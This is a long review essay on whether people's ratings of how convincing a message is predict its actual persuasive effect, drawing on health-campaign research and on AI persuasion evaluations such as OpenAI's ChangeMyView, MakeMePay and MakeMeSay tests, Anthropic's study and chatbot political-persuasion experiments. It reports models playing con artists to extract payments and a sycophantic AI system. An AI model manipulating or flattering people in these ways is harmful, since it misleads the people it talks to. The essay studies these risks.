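A person who agrees that a message is convincing may mean that it convinced them or that it would convince someone else. For *The perceived effectiveness of persuasive messages*, Dillard and Ye asked 155 students and 100 other community members whom they thought of when they judged messages. Most had thought of more than one person or group, and their choices varied with the message. Those who thought of more people or groups gave higher ratings. One message could therefore be rated higher than another just because it made raters think of more audiences.

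Yzer, LoRusso and Nagler (2015), in *On the Conceptual Ambiguity Surrounding Perceived Message Effectiveness*, attribute the differences between rating scales to the lack of work on what the ratings mean. Most researchers want to know how a message affects the rater, but some need the rater to judge how it would affect someone else, such as whether it would help a relative keep to a treatment.

Even a clear question about convincingness may partly measure how strongly people react. Yzer and Vohs had people report their feelings while watching messages and evaluate the messages afterwards. Convincingness and pleasantness turned out to be separate judgments. Convincingness was related to arousal (how stirred up people felt), and pleasantness to whether their feelings were positive or negative. A disturbing film could therefore seem very convincing because it is upsetting, whether or not it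 changes what people do.

Many health researchers now prefer statements about how a message affects the person rating it. Baig and colleagues argue that a question predicts behaviour best when it is as specific as the behaviour, so "This message is informative" should predict quitting less well than a statement about wanting to smoke. Their scale, from the University of North Carolina (UNC), has three statements of this kind. To validate it, researchers asked 999 adults recruited online and national samples of 1,692 adults and 869 adolescents to rate one-line warnings about chemicals in cigarette smoke.

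The UNC scale was reliable and worked similarly for men and women, and for smokers and non-smokers. But at least 55% of participants chose "strongly agree" for each statement, whatever the warning, so the scale is better at identifying weak messages than at separating good ones from excellent ones. A general tendency to give high or low ratings accounted for about 82% of the variation in answers. This fits O'Keefe's suspicion that ratings mostly reflect the rater, although the warnings were also very similar to one another. Only 10% of the adolescents had ever tried smoking, so most were judging whether a message discouraged them from something they had never done. The validation compared the scale with other opinions of the warnings, such as how credible they seemed, and not with changes in behaviour.

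People's ratings of a message's effect on themselves predict their later behaviour better than their ratings of the message itself. Brennan and others found that only the ratings of effects on oneself predicted changes in smoking three weeks later. In the three-week vaping trial, teenagers' first ratings of the advertisements' effect on them had a standardised association of −.38 with susceptibility to vaping, compared with −.17 for their ratings of the advertisements themselves. In both cases, teenagers who gave higher ratings tended to be less susceptible.

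Baig and colleagues found a similar pattern in data from the cigarette-pack trial. When the researchers analysed both kinds of statement together, smokers' ratings of the statements about the message were related to how much attention they had paid to it. Their ratings of the statements about its effect were related to how often they had stubbed out a cigarette early or gone without one, and to whether they had tried to quit. However, the smokers gave these ratings in the same survey in which they reported the past week's behaviour, so someone who had just gone without several cigarettes might infer that the message had discouraged them.

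It is less clear that this wording is better for choosing messages. Smokers who already want to quit may readily agree that a message makes them want to quit, but have no reason to call it informative. Statements about effects on oneself might therefore predict behaviour better because they better measure how ready smokers already were to quit.

In the vaping trial, questions about effects on the viewer separated the advertisements from the neutral videos much more clearly than questions about the videos themselves did. This is some evidence that asking about effects also helps to compare messages. But the advertisements scored higher on both sets of questions, so the trial doesn't show which set to trust when they disagree.

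### People do not always know what influences them

People find it hard to say how a message affected them, even when the question is clear, because they have to work out why they changed. In *Normative Social Influence is Underdetected*, Nolan, Schultz and colleagues tested whether people recognise their neighbours' influence. In a telephone survey of 810 Californians, respondents rated protecting the environment as the most important of four reasons to save energy, and "a lot of other people" doing so as the least important. But their reported efforts to save energy correlated at .45 with how often they thought their neighbours tried to, and at only .06 with how much they thought saving energy protected the environment.

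The survey alone is weak evidence of influence, because people who save energy may assume that their neighbours do too. Nolan and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 981 households in San Marcos, California, randomly assigning each to receive one of five kinds of message on its door. Four kinds gave a reason to save energy: it protects the environment, it benefits society, it saves money, or most people in the community were already doing it. The fifth gave only advice on how to save energy. The researchers read the electricity meters and later asked residents how much the messages had motivated them, from 1 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely").

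The message about neighbours was the most effective, although the residents who read it gave the lowest average rating, 1.76. Those who read about the environment gave the highest, 2.07. Over the first month, the households told about their neighbours used 12.97 kilowatt-hours a day, after adjustment for earlier use, which was about 8% less than the average of 14.17 for the other four groups combined.

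This is unusually direct evidence, because the study randomly assigned messages and measured real behaviour. But the study was small, with usable meter readings from only 46 of the households told about their neighbours. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.3 to 2.1 kilowatt-hours a day, and by the second month the difference was no longer statistically significant. Residents rated the message about neighbours significantly lower than the environmental message, but not significantly lower than the advice alone.

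The experiment also does not show whether residents were unaware that they were copying their neighbours, since some may have known but been too embarrassed to tell an interviewer. Both explanations would make ratings misleading for messages about what other people do, but this does not imply that people would misjudge an ordinary argument, such as a new fact about the cost of air conditioning.

Political pollsters ask for similar judgments when they ask whether an event changed someone's vote. In a 2017 poll of 575 Alabama voters, about 29% said that allegations of sexual misconduct against Roy Moore, a Republican candidate for the Senate, had made them more likely to support him. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, argue that many people who give such answers mean that they support the candidate anyway. They call this response substitution, which means answering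 a different question from the one asked.

Graham and Coppock tested the idea with little-known facts, including an accusation of sexual harassment against Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota. They randomly divided people into groups. One group read about the accusation and answered the usual question about change. Another group could state how likely they were to support Cornish before answering. In a third group, only some people, randomly chosen, read about the accusation before stating their support on a seven-point scale. Everyone in this group then imagined how they would have answered in the other condition.

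| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Said the accusation made them less likely to support Cornish | 87% | 24% |
| Said so after first stating their support | 63% | 38% |
| Change in support, estimated from imagined answers | −0.49 points | −1.07 points |
| Change in support, measured by the experiment | +0.02 points | −2.01 points |

The experiment found that Cornish lost a lot of support among Republicans and almost none among Democrats, presumably because few Democrats would have supported him anyway. Answers to the usual question had suggested that the loss was mainly among Democrats. Across nine topics, having people state their opinion first reduced the share who reported any change by 10 percentage points, as response substitution would predict.

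The usual question also did badly on other topics, giving the wrong direction of change in 12 of 20 comparisons with experiments. The questions about imagined answers gave the wrong direction in 3 of 20. A later correction note, *Errata*, confirms both counts. Twelve errors in 20 is no better than guessing, but some true effects were close to zero, and the groups were often small. In the Cornish example, only 53 Democrats and 37 Republicans answered the usual question without first stating their support.

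The better results from imagined answers suggest that the question is part of the problem, and that people have some idea of what influences them. "This message makes me want to quit" resembles the question that did badly. People who already want to quit may agree with it for that reason, which is one way prior agreement could affect ratings. A pretest could instead ask smokers how much they want to quit, and then how much they think they would want to had they not seen the message.

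It is uncertain whether this would lead to better choices between messages, because Graham and Coppock studied whether people could report the effect of one piece of information, not whether they could tell which of two had the larger effect.

### Length, polish and a factual tone

Ease of reading, which psychologists call fluency, may make a text seem more convincing than a clumsy one with the same arguments. Length and a factual tone could have the same effect on ratings, because a rater can notice them without considering whether the arguments would change anyone's mind. This explanation for why ratings and persuasive effects differ is mostly conjecture. It needs evidence that these features raise ratings without raising persuasive effects to the same degree.

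Some evidence suggests that ratings vary with a message's form. In one study, 1,501 adolescents each rated seven vaping prevention advertisements from a pool of 220. They tended to give higher ratings to advertisements with graphic images and warning symbols, and lower ratings to those with hashtags, statistics or first-person language. So a factual style does not always raise ratings, at least among teenagers. The advertisements also differed in many other ways, and nobody measured their effects, so the low-rated features may have been just as persuasive or may have made the advertisements less persuasive.

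A text's form can also make it more persuasive. People may understand a clear text better, and a longer one has room for more reasons. Telling AI models to argue from information worked well for changing attitudes but poorly for collecting petition signatures, so whether a factual tone deserves a high rating may depend on the goal.

A proper test would vary the writing and the arguments separately. Researchers could write weak and strong arguments for the same proposal and prepare a rough and a polished version of each. One group would rate the messages for persuasiveness, and another would read them and report their views on the proposal. Comparing the effects of polish with those of stronger arguments is necessary because changes to a message often affect ratings more than outcomes. If polish raised ratings as much as stronger arguments did but changed views much less, that would be good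 evidence that fluency helps explain the gap between ratings and effects.

### When ratings should work

Each explanation predicts that ratings will be more accurate in some circumstances than in others.

| Explanation | Ratings should work better when | Ratings should work worse when |
|---|---|---|
| Prior agreement | Raters hold the same views as the people the campaign hopes to change | Many raters already agree, and some messages appeal mainly to them |
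| Unclear question | The question specifies whose behaviour or opinion might change | Different messages make raters think of different audiences |
| Limited self-knowledge | Messages persuade by giving reasons that people recognise and will admit to | Messages work through influences such as other people's behaviour |
| Fluency | The texts are similar in length, style and polish | The texts come from writers or language models with different styles |

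Tohidi and colleagues' study of climate articles offers some evidence against the first prediction, because sceptics were no better than anyone else at forecasting how sceptical readers would react. But they might have done better if they had rated the articles' effect on themselves instead.

Two of the explanations lead to different predictions about asking raters how a message affects them. If the main problem is unclear questions, asking this should improve the choice of message. If it is limited self-knowledge, asking should still fail for messages like the one about neighbours, however clearly researchers word the question. A larger version of the energy experiment could test this by randomly assigning residents to rate either the message itself or its effect on them, and comparing both sets of ratings with the residents' electricity use.

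## What persuasion tests of language models record

Researchers use the word "persuasiveness" for scores from tests that record quite different things. Most of the tests belong to one of four types.

| Type of test | Who responds to the text | What the score records |
|---|---|---|
| Human rating | People | Their opinion of how convincing it is |
| Trained scorer | A model trained on people's ratings | A prediction of people's opinion |
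| Measured effect | People, compared with a control group or with readers of another text | The change in their views or behaviour |
| Simulated persuadee | A language model playing a person | Its stated belief or decision |

Only measured effects are direct evidence that people changed.

### Ratings of AI and human arguments

Until early 2025, OpenAI assessed persuasion as one of four main risks of its new models. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024), which reports safety tests of the o1 model, describes a test based on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. People post an opinion there, such as that guests should take off their shoes by default, and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the original poster's view, the poster awards it a "delta".

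OpenAI collected posts and persuasive human replies, and had its models write replies of their own. It showed evaluators a post with either a human or an AI reply, and asked them to grade the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. From 3,000 of these evaluations, it calculated each model's "percentile", the probability that a randomly chosen reply from the model would have a higher grade than a randomly chosen human one. GPT-4o, o1 and two other models all scored about 80–90%, below the 95% that OpenAI would have considered clearly superhuman.

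A delta records a poster's own report that their view changed, but this test did not use deltas to score the models. Evaluators, rather than the posters, received the AI replies and graded them, without reporting their own views before and after reading them.

A model can therefore reach the 85th percentile without changing anyone's opinion. In the invented example below, evaluators grade nine replies, and an experiment measures how far each reply moves readers away from the original post's opinion.

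| | Average grade of each reply | Measured effect of every reply |
|---|---|---|
| Five human replies | 2.4, 2.8, 3.0, 3.3, 4.1 | 0 points |
| Four AI replies | 3.5, 3.6, 3.8, 4.2 | 0 points |

The AI reply has the higher grade in 17 of the 20 possible pairings of an AI reply with a human one, so the percentile is 85%. Because the percentile is calculated only from the grades, it would still be 85% if every human reply shifted readers' opinions by 5 points and the AI replies shifted nobody's. Someone could easily admire a well-written rebuttal of the post about shoes and still want people to leave their shoes at the door.

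OpenAI concluded from the ChangeMyView test and others that o1 had "human-level persuasion capabilities" and rated its persuasion risk as medium. OpenAI's rules allowed it to release a model only if the risk with safeguards was medium or lower (OpenAI, 2025, *OpenAI o3-mini System Card*). The ChangeMyView test shows only that evaluators usually graded the models' arguments above people's.

OpenAI also showed people two short political messages by different models and asked which was more persuasive. People preferred o1's messages to GPT-4o's 47.1% of the time in December 2024 and 53.3% of the time in January 2025. OpenAI used the latest version of GPT-4o each time, so GPT-4o may have changed between the tests. Whatever the cause, the reversal is a reason not to read much into a win rate this close to 50%, even as a measure of which model's messages people find more persuasive.

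### Ratings of personalized and health messages

Several well-known academic studies also rely mainly on ratings. Noels and colleagues describe one by Simchon and others, in which people rated political advertisements slightly more persuasive when the advertisements matched their personality. In experiments by Matz and others on marketing, health and politics, people generally favoured messages that ChatGPT had adapted to their psychological profile. Matz and others also measured how much people were willing to pay or donate. Personalized messages sometimes raised these amounts, but the gains were smaller and less consistent than those in ratings.

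In an experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts that measured people's support for policies, messages that GPT-4 tailored using up to nine personal attributes worked no better on average than a good generic message. The favourable ratings could still be right, because the studies tailored their messages in different ways. In live debates, for example, GPT-4 changed people's positions more when it had some personal information about them.

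Karinshak and others found that readers rated GPT-3's messages promoting COVID-19 vaccination higher for effectiveness and strength of argument than official messages from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). When the researchers labelled the source, readers preferred messages attributed to human authorities. A label could change how persuasive a message is as well as its rating, so this preference does not show whether the ratings with or without labels better matched how persuasive the messages were.

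Other researchers sometimes cite results like these as evidence of persuasion. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024), in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, list the vaccine study among examples of AI text influencing people and describe GPT-3's messages as more effective than those of professionals. According to Noels and colleagues, however, the advantage was mainly in readers' ratings.

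### A model trained to predict ratings

Pauli, Augenstein and Assent's test uses a trained scorer, which lets researchers compare new language models without recruiting new raters. To build it, they took short texts from news articles, clickbait headlines, presidential debates, ChangeMyView and conversations about donating to charity. GPT-4 and two other models rewrote the texts, making some more persuasive and others less so while keeping their length similar. This produced 2,697 pairs of original and rewritten texts.

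Three raters with degrees in the arts or humanities chose the text in each pair that had more persuasive language. They rated the difference as marginal, moderate or heavy, which counted as 1, 2 or 3 points. If two raters found the rewritten text moderately more persuasive and the third found the original marginally more persuasive, the pair's score would be (2 + 2 − 1)/3, or 1 point in favour of the rewritten text.

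The researchers trained a small language model to predict this score from the two texts. Its predictions had a rank correlation of .845 with the human scores on pairs left out of its training. The difference in length between the texts had a correlation of only .388 with the scores, so the model had learned much more than a preference for longer texts.

Pauli and colleagues define persuasive language as a style of writing that aims to influence the reader, whether or not it succeeds. The model that scored texts for this style had not learned which texts change minds, and they do not suggest that it had. When they told Meta's LLaMA3 to write as a tabloid journalist, its texts scored much higher than when they told it to write for a scientific magazine. But a reader might recognise the tabloid version as an attempt at persuasion and resist it for that reason.

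The raters had the most trouble with texts from the forum ChangeMyView. When the researchers asked models to make these texts more persuasive, the raters' choices agreed with the instructions no better than chance. Pauli and colleagues suspect that the texts contained too much jargon for the models and the raters. It may also be harder to add a more persuasive style to a serious argument than to a headline.

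A scorer that agrees closely with human ratings can still predict persuasion poorly. If human ratings correlate at .25 with measured effects, which corresponds to the 58% hit rate in O'Keefe's review, and the scorer's errors are unrelated to those effects, the scorer would correlate with them at .845 × .25, or about .21. Its hit rate would be 57%. A scorer that matched the raters perfectly would reach only 58%, so improving its agreement with people would barely help.

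### Changes in people's views

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, measured how people's opinions changed in *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024). It chose 28 topics on which few people have firm views, such as the regulation of AI companions and ethical rules for exploring space, and wrote two opposing claims about each. People and five Claude models then wrote arguments of about 250 words for each of the 56 claims. The human writers knew that the most persuasive of them would receive a bonus.

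Readers reported their support for a claim on a scale from 1 to 7, read an argument for it, and then answered again. An argument's score was the average change in support among three readers. Within each of two size classes, arguments by newer Claude models scored higher than those by older ones. Arguments by the most capable model, Claude 3 Opus, did not score significantly differently from those by human writers. Most readers either kept their answer or changed it by one point.

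Three readers per argument are far too few to compare single arguments, but each model wrote four arguments for every claim, which gave 672 readings per model. The human arguments had 504. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 1 point, the margin of error for comparing Opus with people would be about 0.12 points. Opus could therefore have been slightly better or slightly worse than the human writers, who were not experts in persuasion.

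Anthropic used an unusual control in which readers saw arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water. Their answers hardly changed, which shows that they did not simply agree with whatever they read. But the control can't measure how much answers on the real topics would have changed without the arguments, because people who are sure of a fact have little reason to change their answer. This matters less for comparing writers, since any such change should be similar for all of them.

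Readers in the study rated their support for the claim, and the scores are changes in that support. Anthropic writes that newer models were "rated" more persuasive, which is easy to misread as saying that readers rated persuasiveness.

Anthropic also tried to automate the test by having language models report their views before and after reading. The models' scores did not correlate well with the results from people. Anthropic suggests that models may favour their own arguments, agree too readily with whatever they read, or lack the understanding needed to judge persuasion. It did not test these explanations separately.

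### Seven models and a campaign advertisement

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared conversations with AI to political advertising in a much larger experiment. Its two studies tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 people. The issues were whether to raise the US federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents.

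In the first study, conducted in August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned people on the tuition issue to talk with a chatbot, watch a 30-to-60-second campaign video or watch an unrelated video. Everyone then said how much they agreed with the policy. Compared with the unrelated video, conversations with the four models tested raised the share of supporters by an average of 20.3 percentage points, and the campaign video raised it by 13.5 points.

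This is the study's only direct comparison with an advertisement. On the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the campaign video with a blank page, so Chen and colleagues used the effect of an advertisement in an earlier experiment, adjusted for differences between the participants. The adjusted effect was 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the models. The second study, in November 2025, had no advertisement.

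The difference on the tuition issue also doesn't show that AI writes better arguments than people do, because the researchers compared a conversation with a short video and can't separate the advantage of the format from the quality of the arguments. A typical conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot, which could answer each person's objections. For a campaign deciding how to reach voters, the combined effect of format and arguments may still be the useful figure, if voters are willing to talk to a chatbot.

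The second study is more useful for comparing models. Chatbots argued against each person's existing view. They received either a plain instruction to persuade or an instruction, taken from an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, to rely on information. The table gives the effects in percentage points, averaged across both issues and both sides.

| Model | Plain instruction | Instruction to use information |
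|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Averaged over both instructions, Claude ranked first and Grok last, but GPT-5 had the largest effect with the plain instruction and the smallest with the information instruction. The estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 2 to 5 points, though GPT-4.1 had also done worse with the information instruction in the first study. A ranking of models by ratings could therefore match their effects under one instruction but not another, so researchers checking such a ranking need to use the same instructions in both tests.

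Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 score 4,790 conversations for their use of ten strategies, not for how convincing they were. Conversations with more sources and numbers did not change people's views significantly more than others did. People's views changed more in conversations that urged them to act, for example by signing a petition. The urging could be a result of persuasion as well as a cause, because a chatbot may be more likely to suggest a petition to someone who has started to agree with it.

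### Payments by a simulated persuadee

OpenAI's MakeMePay test records the behaviour of a language model that another model tries to persuade. One model plays a con artist trying to obtain a payment. GPT-4o plays the target, with instructions that it has just received $100 and should be rational about using it. OpenAI records how often the target pays and what share of the money it gives away over 1,000 conversations.

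| Con artist | Conversations with a payment | Share of the money obtained |
|---|---|---|
| o1 before safety measures | 24% | 5% |
| o1 as released | 27% | 4% |
| o3-mini before safety measures | 79% | 9% |

The share of conversations that end in a payment and the amount of money received can rank models differently. The released version of o1 obtained payments slightly more often than the earlier version but received less money. The tested version of o3-mini obtained payments about three times as often as the released o1, but its average payment was about $11, compared with $15 for o1. Reporting only the share of successful conversations would exaggerate the difference between those two models.

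In another OpenAI game, MakeMeSay, a model tries to get GPT-4o to say a secret codeword without GPT-4o guessing what the codeword is. The version of o3-mini without safety measures succeeded 73% of the time. Winning requires steering the conversation, but not changing GPT-4o's position on anything.

Both games have clear outcomes and are easy to repeat for each new model. But GPT-4o loses nothing by giving away imaginary money, and a con artist that exploits GPT-4o's habits might fail with people. Noels and colleagues point out that such simulations rely on the assumption that language models reproduce human psychology and resistance to persuasion.

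### How companies treat persuasion now

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, on 15 April 2025. The 2025 version covers risks of severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet the policy's criteria. It also left persuasion out of the policy's "research categories", which are for risks that need further study before OpenAI can track them.

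Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI would no longer specifically evaluate models' persuasive capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would instead rely on rules for its models' behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI based the decision on the kind of harm involved and did not mention any problem with ratings.

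Outside observers disagreed about the change. One AI safety researcher told Fortune (2025) that it seemed reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through terms of service, because the risk is hard to test before release. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI had dropped a category that other companies should have included in their policies too. The difficulty of testing is a good reason to monitor how people use a released model, but it is not evidence that the risk is small.

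Harmful manipulation has since returned in another OpenAI policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which publicly describes how the company handles serious risks under a California law and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The framework covers the use of models for influence operations and election interference, among other things. For cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm and defines levels of capability. It does neither for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory" and considers monitoring after release more suitable than testing beforehand. The framework therefore sets no score, from ratings or measured effects, at which a model would count as too manipulative.

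Google DeepMind, by contrast, announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). Critical capability levels are thresholds at which a model without extra safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model reaches the manipulation level if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. In April 2026, the company added lower levels in some areas to identify less extreme risks sooner.

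Google DeepMind's definition concerns how a model affects people over the course of their interactions with it, so ratings of the model's messages could not establish that it had reached the threshold. A randomized experiment in which people talk with the model would be a direct test. The stakes would have to be low for the experiment to be ethical, so researchers would still have to judge whether the results apply to the dangerous situations that the threshold describes.

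## Experiments that measured both ratings and effects of AI-written text

Several recent experiments recorded both how people rated AI-written text and how the text affected them. These experiments are the most direct evidence on whether such ratings predict persuasion. But they mostly compare two or three kinds of text, or two versions of a chatbot, so each provides only a few comparisons for testing the ratings.

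### Donation appeals

The fundraising study by Caffier and colleagues had two experiments, with 658 and 642 participants. Each person read six posts, three by GPT-4.5 and three by people, without knowing who had written them. In each set of three, one post was generic, one matched the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and one was mismatched. The human writers were students trained in behavioural science in the first experiment, and members of the public competing for prizes in the second.

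The persuasiveness score averaged ratings of three statements, including "This social media post makes me want to donate." That statement is close to an intention to donate, so it should help the score predict donations. The outcome was the share of the ten-cent bonus that participants donated in response to each post.

| | AI posts | Human posts | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
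| First experiment, rating (1 to 7) | 5.09 | 4.84 | 0.16 |
| First experiment, share of bonus | 14.2% | 12.7% | 0.08 |
| Second experiment, rating (1 to 7) | 4.81 | 4.46 | 0.21 |
| Second experiment, share of bonus | 13.3% | 10.5% | 0.13 |

The last column shows each difference divided by the spread of all the answers. Caffier and colleagues report 0.23 for the first difference in ratings because their calculation removes readers' tendency to rate high or low.

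In both experiments, the more effective kind of writer also received higher ratings, but the results are not fully independent because the second experiment reused the first one's AI posts. The differences in donations were about half as large as those in ratings. The ratings may have exaggerated the AI's advantage, but people split ten cents among six charities partly arbitrarily, which alone would shrink the difference in donations.

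The two measures agreed less well about personalization. In the first experiment, both put mismatched posts last and neither showed a significant advantage for personalized posts over generic ones. These are the results of the second, averaged over AI and human posts:

| | Average rating | Share of bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 4.73 | 13.7% |
| Generic | 4.67 | 11.1% |
| Mismatched | 4.50 | 11.0% |

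The order is the same in both columns, but the large gap is in a different place. Readers rated generic posts almost as highly as personalized ones (among AI posts, the two averages were 4.94 and 4.93), but personalized posts brought in 23% more money. The Like buttons were slightly more informative than the ratings, because personalized posts received significantly more favourable responses. This disagreement between ratings and donations is the only such result in the two experiments, so it could be due to chance.

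All of these comparisons are between kinds of post. Caffier and colleagues also report correlations of .34 and .38 between ratings and donations, but these pair each reader's rating of a post with that reader's donation.

### A chatbot with hidden access to heart rates

In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset and hold four spoken conversations each with GPT-4 Turbo. In each conversation, the chatbot argued against an opinion the person held. In two of the four, it also received data on the person's heart rate and pupil size and was instructed to infer their state and adapt its tone. Participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness on a single question from 1 to 7. They also rated their agreement with the opinion on a 7-point scale before and after each conversation.

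In the first two conversations, when nobody knew about the data, the chatbot's average rating was 3.75 with the data and 2.33 without it. Over all four conversations, people's opinions also moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position when it had the data (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). Opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the data and 12 of 46 without it.

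Halfway through, the experimenter told participants about the sensing. Ratings of the chatbot's persuasiveness then dropped by an estimated 1.57 points, and the ratings advantage of having the data shrank from 1.42 points to a statistically insignificant 0.33. But people's opinions moved towards the chatbot's position about as much as before. In interviews, some participants distinguished between how persuasive the chatbot seemed and whether it changed their minds. One thought the chatbot's points were quite valid but did not change an already very strong view.

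Disclosure always came at the midpoint, so something else about the later conversations could have lowered the ratings. The study was also so small that, if the estimate for disclosure was about as precise as the one for the data, opinion movement could have fallen by half a point without the researchers detecting it. The agreement before disclosure is more convincing, because the same people talked to both versions in varying order. But it is still a single comparison between two versions of one chatbot, and the versions also differed in style. About 68% of replies contained a question mark with the data, compared with 92% without it.

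### Labels that name AI as the author

Larger experiments have studied the disclosure of AI authorship by randomly assigning labels. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a GPT-4o message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. One group read that an expert AI model had written the message, another read that a human policy expert had, and a third saw no label. Everyone rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading the message, then rated its accuracy.

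Support rose by 9.74 points on average. The increase was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label, and 0.11 points larger with the AI label than with no label. Neither difference was significant, and the 95% confidence intervals rule out a reduction of more than about 3 points relative to the human label and 2 points relative to no label. The labels did not significantly change accuracy ratings either, so the experiment found no gap between ratings and effects.

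*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a label on a chatbot had equally little effect on persuasion. Conversations raised support for a policy by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 points with it, and the researchers could rule out a label effect larger than 3.7 points. The label also barely changed how warmly people felt about the chatbot or how manipulative they found it, although 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it. However, disclosing that the chatbot intended to persuade did reduce persuasion.

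Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind* describes another experiment in which the supposed source made little difference. Conversations with ChatGPT made people less certain of false or unsupported beliefs whether they thought they were talking to a human expert, ChatGPT or a layperson.

Other studies have found that people give text lower ratings when they believe AI wrote it. Caffier and colleagues cite research on personal advice and emotional support in which people rated AI responses highly until they learned the source. Gallegos and colleagues cite similar preferences for human authors in news, public health messages and appeals for donations. In the two label experiments that measured both ratings and persuasion, however, ratings did not fall when the text was labeled as AI-written. The studies also used different texts and asked different questions, so their combined results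 do not establish that AI authorship lowers ratings without reducing persuasion.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three labels on an AI system that was too ready to agree with its users. A plain AI label did not significantly change any rating of the system. Labels that warned of this tendency to agree lowered ratings of the system's trustworthiness and objectivity by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had limited effect on how far people followed its advice. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) likewise found lower accuracy ratings but limited broader effects.

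Neither result shows how persuasive people found the arguments, since a person can distrust a system or doubt a text and still find its argument convincing. Ratings of the sycophantic system also fell only slightly. In the vaping trials described earlier, differences in outcomes were between a fifth and a half as large as differences in ratings. If the same were true here, the warnings would have reduced the system's influence by less than 0.1 standard deviations, which is hard to distinguish from no effect.

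### People who say that a chatbot changed their mind

Researchers can ask people whether a text persuaded them instead of whether it is persuasive. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) did this with 770 Italian adults, who each had four weekly chats with one of four language models about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. After every chat, they rated from 1 to 100 how convinced they were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion.

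Participants' answers about their conviction looked quite different from their answers about how much their opinion had changed. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) report in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* that people who were highly convinced after the first chat rarely became much less so in later weeks. Yet answers between 60 and 90 were especially common on the question about opinion change. In one example from the dataset description, a participant answered 100 for conviction and 50 for change. Carrillo and colleagues interpret the reports of change as a feeling of having been influenced, not as a measure of lasting change in belief.

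That reading is reasonable, but the study did not measure the effect of the chats. It had no control group, and the researchers first asked about conviction after the first chat, so they could not detect any fall during that chat. The answers also need not conflict, because a person might learn a great deal about climate change and become more confident of their original arguments. The researchers told the models to point out fallacies in the participant's arguments and keep to the subject, but gave them no position to argue for.

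People who trusted language models more, as measured before each chat, also reported more opinion change. Their reports may therefore partly reflect what they already thought of AI, much as smokers' ratings of anti-smoking messages may reflect how ready they were to quit.

Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, recorded the opinions of 266 Americans before and after GPT-4o argued with most of them about one of 50 topics. The rest, a control group, read an opposing statement instead. On a five-point scale, opinions changed by an average of 0.87 points after an ordinary chat, 0.93 after a chat personalized to the participant and 0.75 after reading the statement. The differences between the chats and the statement were not significant. The averages count changes in either direction, so they include people who moved away from the chatbot's position and people whose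 answers varied at random.

Participants could also mark individual replies as persuasive. Jiang and colleagues compared these marks with changes of stance during the chat, for the 73 people whose opinions had changed by the end. These participants marked 50% of replies using personal stories as persuasive, the highest share for any kind of reply. But questions about real organizations or sources most often came before a change of stance, 83% of the time. Participants marked 34% of logical appeals as persuasive, and 50% of logical appeals came before a change of stance.

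This suggests that the kinds of reply people find persuasive are not always the ones that change their minds, but the evidence is weak. The researchers did not randomly assign the kinds of reply, and they used a language model to judge whether someone's stance had changed. They also left out everyone whose opinion ended up unchanged, which removed many of the cases in which a reply seemed persuasive but failed.

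Self-reports were better predictors of effects on attitudes in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. Across different kinds of AI conversation, how much people said they had learned correlated at .85 with the effect on their attitudes and at −.16 with the effect on their behaviour. The reported significance levels imply only about eight kinds of conversation, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from about .36 to .97 for attitudes and from −.78 to .61 for behaviour. The attitude result suggests that questions about people's own experience of a conversation may help predict persuasion, although learning is not the same as being persuaded. The behaviour result is too imprecise to tell whether such questions can predict action.

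### Whether the comparison with human writers depends on the outcome

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* combined 12 comparisons of AI and humans from seven studies and found almost no difference overall. A meta-analysis could in principle show whether AI does better against human writers on ratings than on measured effects, but only two of these comparisons used ratings of persuasiveness, both from the study of GPT-3's messages about COVID-19 vaccines. Eight others measured attitudes or agreement, one measured an intention, and one measured whether people followed the persuader's advice in a quiz. For each study, the researchers chose the outcome closest to a real change in belief or behaviour, and used ratings only if nothing else was available.

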